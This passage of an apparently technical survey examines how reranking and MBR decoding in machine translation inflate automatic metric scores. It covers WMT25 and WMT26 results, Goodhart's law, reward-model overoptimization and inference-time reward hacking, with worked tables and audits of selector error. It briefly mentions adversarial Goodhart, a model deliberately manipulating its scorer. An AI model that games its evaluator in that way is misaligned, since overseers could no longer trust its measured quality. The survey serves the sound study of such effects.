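Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion using human ratings from WMT24. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Tower system, which used MBR decoding with COMET, and GPT-4, which did not, against four other systems. Tower's advantage on COMET was larger than its advantage with the raters justified. This comparison is less controlled than the others because Tower and GPT-4 differ in much more than how they choose an output. The team's proposed correction, MintAdjust, uses metrics that played no part in the selection to estimate the score the compromised metric would have given.

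### WMT25 as a field test

Competitions show whether metric bias matters outside controlled experiments. WMT25 ranked the submitted systems first by AutoRank, an average of the five evaluators in the Egyptian Arabic table, and then by human ratings. The organisers had warned of bias toward reranked systems and averaged several metrics to limit it. They conceded, however, that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some teams had tuned their systems on language-model judges as well.

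Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in every language pair but one. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. No reranking was reported for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but its reinforcement learning used XCOMET-XXL and a DeepSeek V3 judge as rewards, and AutoRank includes metrics closely related to both.

The published tables allow a broader check. Thirteen language pairs remain after leaving out Egyptian Arabic and the two pairs that AutoRank scored with an overlap metric alone. For each, one can order the human-rated machine systems by AutoRank and by human score, and count how many places each system moves. Systems that reported using MBR decoding or quality estimation fell by 1.5 places on average. The rest, apart from Shy-hunyuan-MT, rose by about one. Individual systems varied far more:

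| System | Reported selection method | Language pairs | Average change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2x | MBR decoding | 2 | −9.5 |
| Kaze-MT | QE reranking | 1 | −5.0 |
| Yolu | MBR decoding | 10 | −3.6 |
| Laniqo | MBR decoding and QE | 11 | −3.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | None, but trained on metrics | 13 | −2.5 |
| UvA-MT | None | 12 | −2.4 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR decoding | 13 | −2.3 |
| Wenyiil | MBR decoding and QE | 10 | +0.7 |
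| Algharb | MBR decoding and QE | 10 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4 | None | 13 | +4.1 |

The average difference fits the theory, but some systems in the table do not. Algharb and Wenyiil both reranked, yet did better in human evaluation than on metrics, and raters ranked Algharb first in English–Chinese. UvA-MT reported no reranking, yet it fell as far between metrics and human evaluation as CommandA-WMT, which did rerank.

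A fall in rank can have several other causes. Most of the systems that reranked were small models tuned for translation, while many of the others were large and general-purpose. If the metrics score the style of the large models too low, Claude 4 would rise and the small models would fall even if nobody had reranked. A system that starts in first place can only stay there or fall. Human ratings also have problems. Annotators' scores for English–Chinese correlated at only 0.23 with each other, and for Serbian, some raters marked every word of UvA-MT's output as an error because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

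Training on metrics inflated Shy-hunyuan-MT's scores, but it was still a good system despite falling a few places. With 7 billion parameters, it was the best system in the competition's class for small open models in 10 language pairs.

### Kaze-MT and its rivals in Japanese–Chinese

Kaze-MT is the most informative WMT25 entry because it did almost nothing except rerank. As Tan and Monz (2025) describe in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, the language model Qwen2.5-72B, with no further training, produces 512 Chinese translations of each Japanese paragraph. Three estimators rank them: CometKiwi-22, MetricX-24 without a reference, and ReMedy-24, which Tan and Monz developed. The system selects the translation with the best average rank.

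Kaze-MT ranked fourth of 41 systems on AutoRank, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In the human evaluation it ranked between 8th and 13th, behind both models. The drop is slightly smaller than it looks because the human ranking includes the reference translation, which came first. Tan and Monz offer two explanations. AutoRank includes metrics related to the estimators used for selection, and automatic metrics in general may depend more on surface features such as length than on the accuracy and tone that people care about.

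The result doesn't show that reranking made the translations worse, because nobody rated Qwen2.5-72B's ordinary output as a baseline. Reranking may well have helped, but by less than the automatic scores implied, and human raters did score Kaze-MT better than the larger and newer Qwen3-235B (8.6 points of error against 10.9). The result does show that using an ensemble of estimators has limits. Kaze-MT averaged ranks over three estimators, much as Kovacs and colleagues did over a wider mixture, and its automatic scores were still more favorable than its human ones.

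The three systems with the best CometKiwi-XL scores in this language pair, In2x, Laniqo and Yolu, all used MBR decoding. Human raters placed In2x between 10th and 13th, Yolu 16th or 17th, and Laniqo last of the 19 entries.

In2x is the most relevant case for the measured gap. It ranked first on CometKiwi-XL, which uses no reference, and second on XCOMET-XL, which uses one. If those two metrics had served as estimator and oracle, both would have ranked it near the top. The Command A judge ranked In2x 15th, much closer to the human evaluation.

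### WMT26 and the move to language-model judges

WMT (2026) announced that it would release no preliminary automatic ranking for its 2026 competition and would have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. That protects the results from metric bias, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the 2025 comparison in the same form.

At least one team replaced estimators with a language model that compares candidates two at a time. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), from the same Amsterdam laboratory as Kaze-MT, describe this method in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. The model compares each pair twice, with the order swapped to cancel its bias toward one position, and the candidate with the best record is selected.

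They tested the idea on human-scored WMT25 translations, drawing eight per source text. The table shows each selector's Kendall correlation with the human ranking, and how often it picked the best of the eight English–Chinese translations. Random selection would pick the best one 12.5% of the time.

| Selector | Correlation, English–Chinese | Correlation, English–Russian | Best translation found, English–Chinese |
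|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.22 | 0.31 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4, in pairs | 0.21 | 0.31 | 20% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 0.05 | 0.09 | 14% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.02 | 0.06 | 18% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 15% |

The estimators' correlations are close to zero. Metric bias could explain part of this, because the translations came from up to 18 systems, some of which had already been optimised for these metrics. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, since CometKiwi-22's agreement with the WMT25 raters barely improved when the organisers of the metrics evaluation excluded such systems.

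In the same paper, Wu and colleagues still follow the older practice when they justify how they generate candidates. They cite an experiment in which CometKiwi-XL selected the outputs and reference-based COMET and MetricX scored them. The advantage it found may be real, but the design can't rule out that COMET and CometKiwi simply give high scores to the same kinds of output.

Language-model judges can also be related to each other and to the models they score. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 for MBR decoding in Chinese-to-English translation, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and a second judge's score rose slightly, while COMET and chrF both fell. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models favour outputs from their own model family.

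Wu and colleagues' final system generates candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among them. If Gemini misinterprets a phrase when translating, it may make the same mistake when judging. A human reference could expose the error, provided the oracle that compares the candidates with it is not also Gemini.

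## What happens as the number of candidates grows

Most of the evidence so far comes from candidate pools of a fixed size. Varying the pool size, N, is another way to tell the three readings apart, because they imply different things about the true quality of the selected output as N grows.

If the estimator's errors are ordinary noise, true quality keeps rising as candidates are added, but more and more slowly. In the normal model the gain is bE, and E is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 2.07 for 32 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from 32 to 1,000 adds only slightly more than going from 4 to 32. Reference bias widens the measured gap, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate worded like the oracle's reference, but it doesn't change the gain in true quality, since QE reranking never uses the reference. But if selection exploits the estimator's mistakes, true quality can rise to a peak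 and then fall.

The measured gap isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, because in the normal model it widens with N whatever the cause. Telling the curves apart requires measuring true quality, or something close to it, at several pool sizes.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into four forms. Two of them matter most for reranking.

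**Regressional** Goodhart is regression toward the mean. If a score is true quality plus independent normal noise, a candidate's expected advantage in quality is its advantage in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When true quality and the estimator's error have equal variance, a candidate that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The score overstates the gain, as in the winner's curse, but higher-scoring candidates are still better on average, so this effect alone can't make true quality fall.

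**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when a pattern that holds among the ordinary outputs a scorer learned from breaks down among the unusual outputs that get the highest scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer that learned to give higher scores to longer answers, because longer answers were better in its training data, and continues to do so past the point where length helps.

The other two forms are causal Goodhart, where the score relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and adversarial Goodhart, where the model deliberately manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues expected the causal form to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, and thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial form.

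### Why the tail of the errors matters

Suppose half of a model's candidates are good and half are bad. The estimator's score is 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a bad one, plus a random error. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is good, for four kinds of error.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Normal errors, twice as wide for bad candidates |
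|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 (2 for bad candidates in the last column), and the Laplace errors have a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The winning score rises with the pool size N, so reading down a column shows what happens as N grows.

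To score 10, a bad candidate needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. With normal errors, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the candidate is almost certainly good. With the heavy-tailed errors, the ratio is only 1.5, so an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the winner of a huge pool is hardly better than a random pick. With Laplace errors, which lie in between, the gain over a random pick stops growing but doesn't disappear.

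In the last column, selecting from a large pool does worse than picking at random, even though the errors are normal and so have light tails. The estimator's errors vary more on bad candidates, so almost all the very high scores go to them. This seems a realistic worry for translation, since developers train estimators mostly on the output of competent systems.

At a score of 2, all four columns are fairly close, so a test on ordinary candidates could easily miss the difference between an estimator that improves with N and one that eventually fails.

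*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results for bounded quality. It also simulates pools of up to 512 candidates at six levels of correlation between score and quality. With normal errors, the selected candidate's quality never fell as the pool grew. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it peaked and then fell at all six levels, though a higher correlation moved the peak and softened the fall. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is almost normal, any fall would come beyond 512 candidates.

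### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of such curves for language models. They studied reward models, which are learned scorers that predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer and play the same role as a quality estimator. Measuring a curve with human raters would have taken a great many ratings, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then chose responses with a proxy and scored the choices with the gold model.

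They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the model's ordinary one. For best-of-n selection they used

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of KL, they fitted the gold score's gain as

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The α term is the gain that grows steadily with selection, after discounting for regression toward the mean. The β term is the loss that eventually outweighs this gain, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β. They chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it still fitted well when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

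The formula implies that the gain falls very gradually after its peak. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If the peak came at 100 candidates, a pool of 1,024 would still keep about 92% of the peak gain, and the gain would reach zero only at around five million candidates. Comparing only one candidate with 1,024 would show a large improvement but would not reveal that 100 would have been better.

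The gold model was itself a learned reward model, so the experiment measured how well one learned scorer approximates another. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and the gold model shared mistakes, quality as judged by people might have peaked earlier or fallen further than the gold score did.

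Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but they couldn't find a simple description of its effect on α and β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports a rule for how the gain from selection depends on the amount of data. A 70-billion-parameter gold model, also a learned model, labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and proxies trained on those pairs chose among up to 8,192 responses. The largest gain across pool sizes grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. For the smallest proxy, this fitted barely better than the plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact formula is uncertain. Under either formula, a fixed set of human judgments limits how much selection can gain, and raising that limit takes many times more data.

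### An exact example of a peak and a fall

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) avoids the problem of a learned gold model by using an invented example small enough to calculate exactly. The model in this example has only five possible outputs, each with a known true reward, and two flawed scorers rate them.

| Output | Share of samples | True reward | Score A | Score B |
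|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is nearly accurate for the three common outputs but badly wrong for the two rare ones. Selection returns an output if it is in the pool and no higher-scoring output is. If F is the share of samples that score no higher than a given output, and F′ is the share that score lower, the chance of returning that output with n candidates is Fⁿ − F′ⁿ. This gives the following averages for selection by score A.

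| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At first, a larger pool is more likely to contain c, the best output. Output e does little harm in pools of eight, because only about 4% of them contain it, but nearly every pool of 1,024 does. With 87 or more candidates, selection does worse than a random pick.

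Score A has a correlation of 0.93 with true reward across the model's ordinary samples. Under the normal model, a scorer with that correlation would recover 93% of the available gain at every pool size. But a score can have a high average correlation and still be useless for choosing from a large pool.

Score B has its largest error on the most common output, so selection lowers true reward immediately, from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four. Whether true reward rises to a peak before falling therefore depends on how rare the overrated outputs are.

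### Up to 1,024 translations

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, measured similar curves for QE reranking. They sampled up to 1,024 translations per source text from five sizes of Qwen2.5, in seven language pairs, and used CometKiwi-22 to choose among them.

In the six language pairs with plentiful training data, scores on the learned metrics were still rising at 1,024 candidates. BLEU and ChrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. The table shows the results for English–Chinese with the 7-billion-parameter model.

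| Candidates | BLEU | ReMedy | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 64.6 | 3.10 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 66.6 | 2.52 | 77.0 |
| 1,024 | 35.4 | 67.0 | 2.31 | 79.1 |

Eight candidates gave 83% of the total gain on ReMedy, 73% on MetricX and 61% on XCOMET. The normal model predicts 44%, so these curves flatten sooner than ordinary noise alone would predict. Near-duplicate candidates or a ceiling on quality could explain this. XCOMET, from the same family as CometKiwi, kept rising the most, which is consistent with metric bias causing part of the later gain.

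Tan and colleagues also had four bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations of 50 segments on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Some of the best evidence for QE reranking is that the ratings improved for every model, even with an old estimator and a very large candidate pool, so the estimator's errors can't have erased the gain.

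Tan and colleagues compared against a single random sample, though, which is a weak baseline. Kovacs and colleagues compared QE picks from 128 samples with greedy decoding and found no gain in human ratings. Both results could hold if much of the benefit in the first test came from avoiding bad random samples. The gain in that test also shrinks from as much as 23 points for the smaller models to about 5 for the largest, and with only 50 segments, the smaller differences are uncertain.

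The results differed for English–Icelandic, the one pair with little training data. The learned metrics still rose steadily, but BLEU and ChrF++ dropped sharply for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the models often switched to other languages, such as Chinese. In their example, a sentence about prison oversight, the picks from up to 64 candidates are garbled Icelandic, with CometKiwi scores of 0.30 to 0.36. The pick from 256 contains a stretch of Chinese and scores 0.41, and the pick from 1,024 is almost entirely Chinese and scores 0.80.

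The Chinese is a reasonable translation of the English, so CometKiwi seems to have given it a high score for accuracy without penalizing the wrong language. Like output e, it is a rare kind of candidate with a greatly inflated score, which a small pool seldom contains. The reference-based learned metrics rose as well, so an oracle built on one of them would not have revealed the problem. Greedy decoding might not have helped much, because the Icelandic candidates were so poor, but a user who wanted Icelandic would probably not consider the largest pool's choice an improvement.

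### Whole documents, and a selector that fails early

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested pools of 2 to 32 candidates on longer texts, between English and Japanese in both directions. Its best learned estimator, SLIDE, runs CometKiwi over a sliding window of sentences and averages the scores. Selecting with SLIDE raised BLEURT by 2.00 points with two candidates and 5.09 with 32.

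If the gain had grown in proportion to E, the first figure would imply a gain of about 7.3 points at 32 candidates. So the curve flattens early here too, though it was still rising at the largest pool. Some of the gain may come from metric bias. Mrozinski and colleagues acknowledge this risk but had no human ratings to check it, so the 5.09 points are better evidence of higher BLEURT scores than of higher quality.

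One of their other selectors shows how a peak can arise in translation. EAPrompt asks a language model to list a translation's major and minor errors and turns the list into a score. With translations from ALMA-7B, a language model trained for translation, its picks changed as follows:

| Candidates | COMET-22 | BLEURT | GPT-4.1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
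| 8 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| 32 | 71.3 | 48.6 | 51.5 |

The COMET-22 score peaked at two candidates and ended below its starting point, the BLEURT score peaked at eight, and the GPT judge's score was still rising slightly at 32. These results differ on whether and when adding candidates does harm, but the selector can clearly overrate bad translations, and a larger pool would be more likely to contain such translations. If the language model fails to produce a usable list of errors, the translation gets the same score as a perfect one. A nonsensical translation may also get only one major error, while a readable one gets several small ones. When Mrozinski and colleagues added a category for critical errors with a weight of 100, the COMET-22 score at 32 candidates improved from 71.3 to 71.9, still below the baseline.

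### How many candidates are enough

Chen and colleagues' method, QUIT, generates candidates eight at a time, records the best score after each batch, and stops when that score has varied by no more than 0.001 over a window of several batches. With windows of 4, 8 and 16 batches, QE reranking stopped after an average of about 57, 129 and 273 candidates, respectively, out of a maximum of 512. The 8-batch window made the whole process 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast, with little change in most scores.

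The purpose was to save time, but the results also show what the extra candidates add. The table gives QE reranking's scores for the translation model Hy-MT2 on the WMT24 test set, but the candidate counts are averages over three models and two test sets. The scores in the last column come from Gemma 4, a language model that Chen and colleagues prompted to find errors in the style of MQM.

| Candidates | CometKiwi-22 | XCOMET | ChrF++ | Gemma's error score (lower is better) |
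|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 57 | 0.829 | 0.881 | 48.8 | 2.03 |
| About 129 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 48.5 | 2.06 |
| About 273 | 0.834 | 0.882 | 48.2 | 2.16 |
| 512 | 0.837 | 0.880 | 47.7 | 2.37 |

As the number of candidates grows, the CometKiwi score of the selected output rises, XCOMET hardly changes, and both ChrF++ and Gemma's error score get worse. True quality therefore seems to peak somewhere below 100 candidates. For MBR decoding with the same model and test set, Gemma's error score stayed between 1.78 and 1.80 across the same settings.

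This pattern doesn't always hold. Gemma's error score was worse at 512 candidates than at the earliest of these stopping points in three of the six combinations of model and test set, and better in the other three. It got worse for Hy-MT2 on both test sets and better for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three models, on both. A large pool may help a weak model more because there are more bad candidates to avoid. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of the response-generating model and found that the larger one gained less from selection but didn't peak noticeably earlier.

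For well-resourced languages, the translation data mostly support a curve that rises and flattens, with hints of a small decline for strong models. The English–Icelandic results support a real decline. The human ratings don't show where the decline begins, because none of these experiments had people rate one model's QE picks at several pool sizes. Tan and colleagues' ratings cover only 1 and 1,024 candidates, and Kovacs and colleagues' cover 128. That leaves no human ratings of a single model's picks between 2 and 127 candidates, the range where BLEU and ChrF++ peak and where most practical pool sizes lie.

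### Stopping at the right pool size

If true quality peaks and then falls as the pool grows, the simplest remedy is to stop sampling at the peak. QUIT doesn't do this because it tracks the estimator's highest score, which never falls as candidates are added. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four possible curves for true quality: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Its method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both estimator scores and true ratings to search for the setting that gives the highest true quality. In ordinary reranking, that setting is the number of candidates. The search is easy when the curve has a single peak, but it still requires true ratings.

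HedgeTune can also tune softer kinds of selection. In soft best-of-n, the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and as λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n selection. In the invented pool of four translations, QE reranking always chose C, which had 5 points of MQM error. With λ = 10, soft selection would choose C 46% of the time, A 31%, B 21% and D 2%, for an average error of 2.7 points. Softening helps here because the top-scoring candidate is a poor choice, but it makes the result worse when the top-scoring candidate is the best one.

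Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. The user sets only the average number of candidates, whereas soft best-of-n requires a pool size and λ. For a given average score, Best-of-Poisson stays almost as close to the model's ordinary output as any method could.

Pessimistic selection discounts high scores that may be wrong. Gui and colleagues describe two such methods. Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a rule whose results shouldn't deteriorate as the number of candidates grows. Best-of-Tails (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and uses that estimate to move between optimistic and pessimistic selection. It needs no true ratings, which would make it attractive for translation, but the tail of the scores doesn't show whether the candidates in it are good. In Gui and colleagues'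 tests, a simple measure of the scores' spread in the tail was a poor predictor of trouble.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues check true quality directly in the top tail of the score distribution, because selection from a large pool uses only that part. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. They prove that the curve of true quality against pool size can't change direction more often than the curve of true quality against score rank. If the highest-ranked candidates are still the best ones, adding candidates won't lower true quality.

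The audit has four steps:

1. Collect a pool of candidates for each input, with a true rating for every candidate.
2. Rank each pool by the estimator's score and average the true ratings at each rank.
3. Subtract the overall average rating from the average in the top slice. A negative result means the estimator's favourites are worse than random picks.
4. Where the result is negative, use half of the data to choose a cap on the number of candidates, and test the cap on the other half.

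Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using pools of 32 responses. Only six of the 65 combinations had a negative result, all on the same programming benchmark. On that benchmark, Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates, and its share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three other models made results worse as soon as there was any selection, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32 candidates.

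Capping the pool raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six flagged combinations, compared with always using 32 candidates. Soft selection by rank gained just as much. The audit was no better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.983 and 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. Wahi's example proves that a score can rank ordinary candidates well and fail among the highest-scoring ones, but in these data the reward models that failed there were mostly poor at ranking in general.

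The audit's findings may not hold for pools larger than the ones it examined. A kind of output that appears once in 1,000 samples, as fluent Chinese might among translations into Icelandic, will usually be missing from a pool of 32. The audit also didn't cover translation, where people would have to supply the true ratings. A translation team could reduce the cost of rating a large pool by having raters score only the estimator's top few candidates and, for comparison, a random sample of the rest.

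## What tasks with an exact answer check show about estimator error

When a task has an exact check, such as tests for a program or the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle can choose by something close to true quality. This removes two of the three explanations for the gap. In the statistical model, an exact check means a = 1, so the oracle has no bias toward one reference's wording and no errors that the estimator could share. The apparent loss, 1 − c, then equals 1 − b, which is proxy error alone, and a perfect estimator would eliminate the gap.

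The oracle also takes a simpler form. An **any-of-k oracle** counts a task as solved if at least one of k candidates passes the check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the usual way to estimate its success rate. If g of G samples are correct, the chance that k of them drawn at random include a correct one is

1 − (G − g choose k) / (G choose k)

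With 4 correct answers among 32 samples, an any-of-5 oracle succeeds 51% of the time and a random pick 12.5% of the time.

A task is **recoverable** if the default answer, the one the user would get without selection, is wrong but another candidate is right. A selector can improve accuracy only on recoverable tasks. When the default answer is already right, the selector can at best return a right answer and may replace it with a wrong one.

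### Six ways to choose from the same five programs

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) used this accounting to compare selectors on fixed pools. The language model Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Three rounds of sampling gave 2,888 pools for the comparison, of which 339 were recoverable. The default was the first program in each pool, which can serve as the baseline for recovery shares because it is a random draw.

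| Selector | Problems solved | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | – | – | 0% |
| Smaller language model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
| Tests written by a language model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Language model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 69% |
| Any-of-5 oracle | 84.1% | 339 | 0 | 100% |

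The same-family model selected a correct program in 59% of the recoverable pools. Its recovery share was only about half that because it also replaced correct programs with wrong ones in other pools. It did this in only 4.7% of the pools where the first program was correct, but there were six times as many of those pools as recoverable ones.

The generated tests did almost no harm, but they recovered only about 23% of the recoverable pools. The selector kept the first program on nearly two-thirds of the problems because there were no usable tests or no program passed them.

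Hu also measured how well each set of tests agreed with the official verdicts on individual programs. The correlation was 0.825 for the public tests and 0.248 for the generated ones, not far from their recovery shares of 69% and 23%. The statistical model predicts this match, but some of it must be luck, because pass-or-fail verdicts aren't normally distributed and these correlations pool all the problems.

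The public tests come with the problem statement and may overlap with the official ones, so Hu treats them as a partial oracle. The two language-model selectors, which are a better counterpart to a translation estimator, missed 70% and 83% of the oracle's gain. Estimator error can therefore produce a very large gap even without a biased reference.

The language-model selectors did worse on mathematics in Hu's results. On 250 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, again sampled three times, they did worse than a majority vote among the five answers, and slightly worse than the first answer. Voting works much like MBR decoding. The best selector was a vote that used algebra to recognise equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5, and it beat ordinary voting by 4.7 percentage points.

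On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, all five answers were the same in 88% of pools, and only 3% of pools were recoverable. Because the pools contained so few alternatives, the oracle was only three points ahead of the first answer. Selecting with the same-family estimator was worse than keeping the first answer, since it fixed 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones, for a recovery share of −56%.

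### Five attempts at repairing a bug

Software developers can often test several candidates before choosing one, which makes selection easier. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, studied this with three program-repair systems and the 300 bugs from real software projects in SWE-bench Lite. They told each system where the fault was and drew ten patches per bug. The table shows the share of bugs for which at least one patch in the set passed all the tests.

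| System | One patch | Best practical five | Best five of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 40.3% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| KGCompass | 43.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| ExpeRepair | 39.0% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 48.7% |

The best five patches capture 86% to 88% of the gain from going from one patch to ten. The best practical ordering for each system captures 72% or 73%. These figures aren't comparable with Hu's recovery shares, because the selector picks five patches for each bug and only one has to work.

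The "best five" result is also lower than a perfect selector would achieve. A perfect selector would put a working patch first for every bug that has one, so it would reach the all-ten figure with a single attempt. Since the best five fall short of that figure, Zhao and colleagues' method evidently ranks the ten sampling runs once for all the bugs instead of ranking the patches separately for each bug. The practical orderings trail the best five by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points and a perfect selector by 2.7 to 3.6.

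A more sophisticated selector did not always help. For ExpeRepair, trying the five patches a language model ranked highest solved 44.0% of bugs, while trying the first five generated solved 46.0%. The pools also contained many near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues grouped similar patches into families and found fewer than two families per pool on average, so a shortlist of five could easily consist mostly of variants of one fix.

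### Random errors and blind spots

These experiments measure how much selectors lose but don't control what kind of mistake they make. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, deliberately made an exact checker less accurate. A one-billion-parameter model answered 512 grade-school word problems from GSM8K 32 times each. Hou then either reversed a fixed share of the checker's verdicts at random or had it check only the format of the answer.

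| How the answer was chosen | Right answers | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |
| Random pick | 20.9% | 0% |

A 10% error rate eliminated 43% of the available gain. Hou attributes this to selection keeping only the top-ranked candidate, so nothing averages out the noise. The effect of errors also depends on how many answers are wrong. If only one of 32 answers is right, a checker that reverses 10% of its verdicts will accept about three of the 31 wrong ones. Picking at random among the accepted answers then finds the right one only about 27% of the time, compared with about 90% if half the answers are right. Random errors therefore reduce accuracy most on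 hard questions, where an exact checker would help most.

The format check is perfectly consistent, but it fails because it gives a well-formed wrong answer the same score as a right one. Hou also used the damaged checkers to train the model, and the two kinds of error had different effects. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that an exact checker gave. With the format check, the figures were 30% and 16%, while the share of well-formed answers rose to 97%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, but the format check rewarded well-formed wrong answers every time.

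Repeated checking can do some of this averaging for a selector. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for how often a selector succeeds when it picks at random among accepted answers. Let p be the share of right answers to a question, t the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches

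pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that a quarter of the answers to each question are right, and that the checker accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If the checker's errors are random, the selector succeeds 77% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts cuts the share of wrong answers accepted to 2.8% and raises the success rate to 92%. A majority of nine raises it above 99%.

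Now suppose that the same errors all fall on one question in ten, where the checker accepts every wrong answer. The selector succeeds on a quarter of those questions and on all the others, for an average of 92.5%. This is much better than 77%, so a blind spot isn't necessarily worse than random error for a single pick. But running the same checker again won't improve the average.

Real judges make both kinds of mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one changed the success rate by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA questions, where the judges were less often wrong on the same answers, the same change raised it by as much as 4.8 points. This fits Kovacs and colleagues' results for related and unrelated translation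 metrics.

### Measuring a checker before using it

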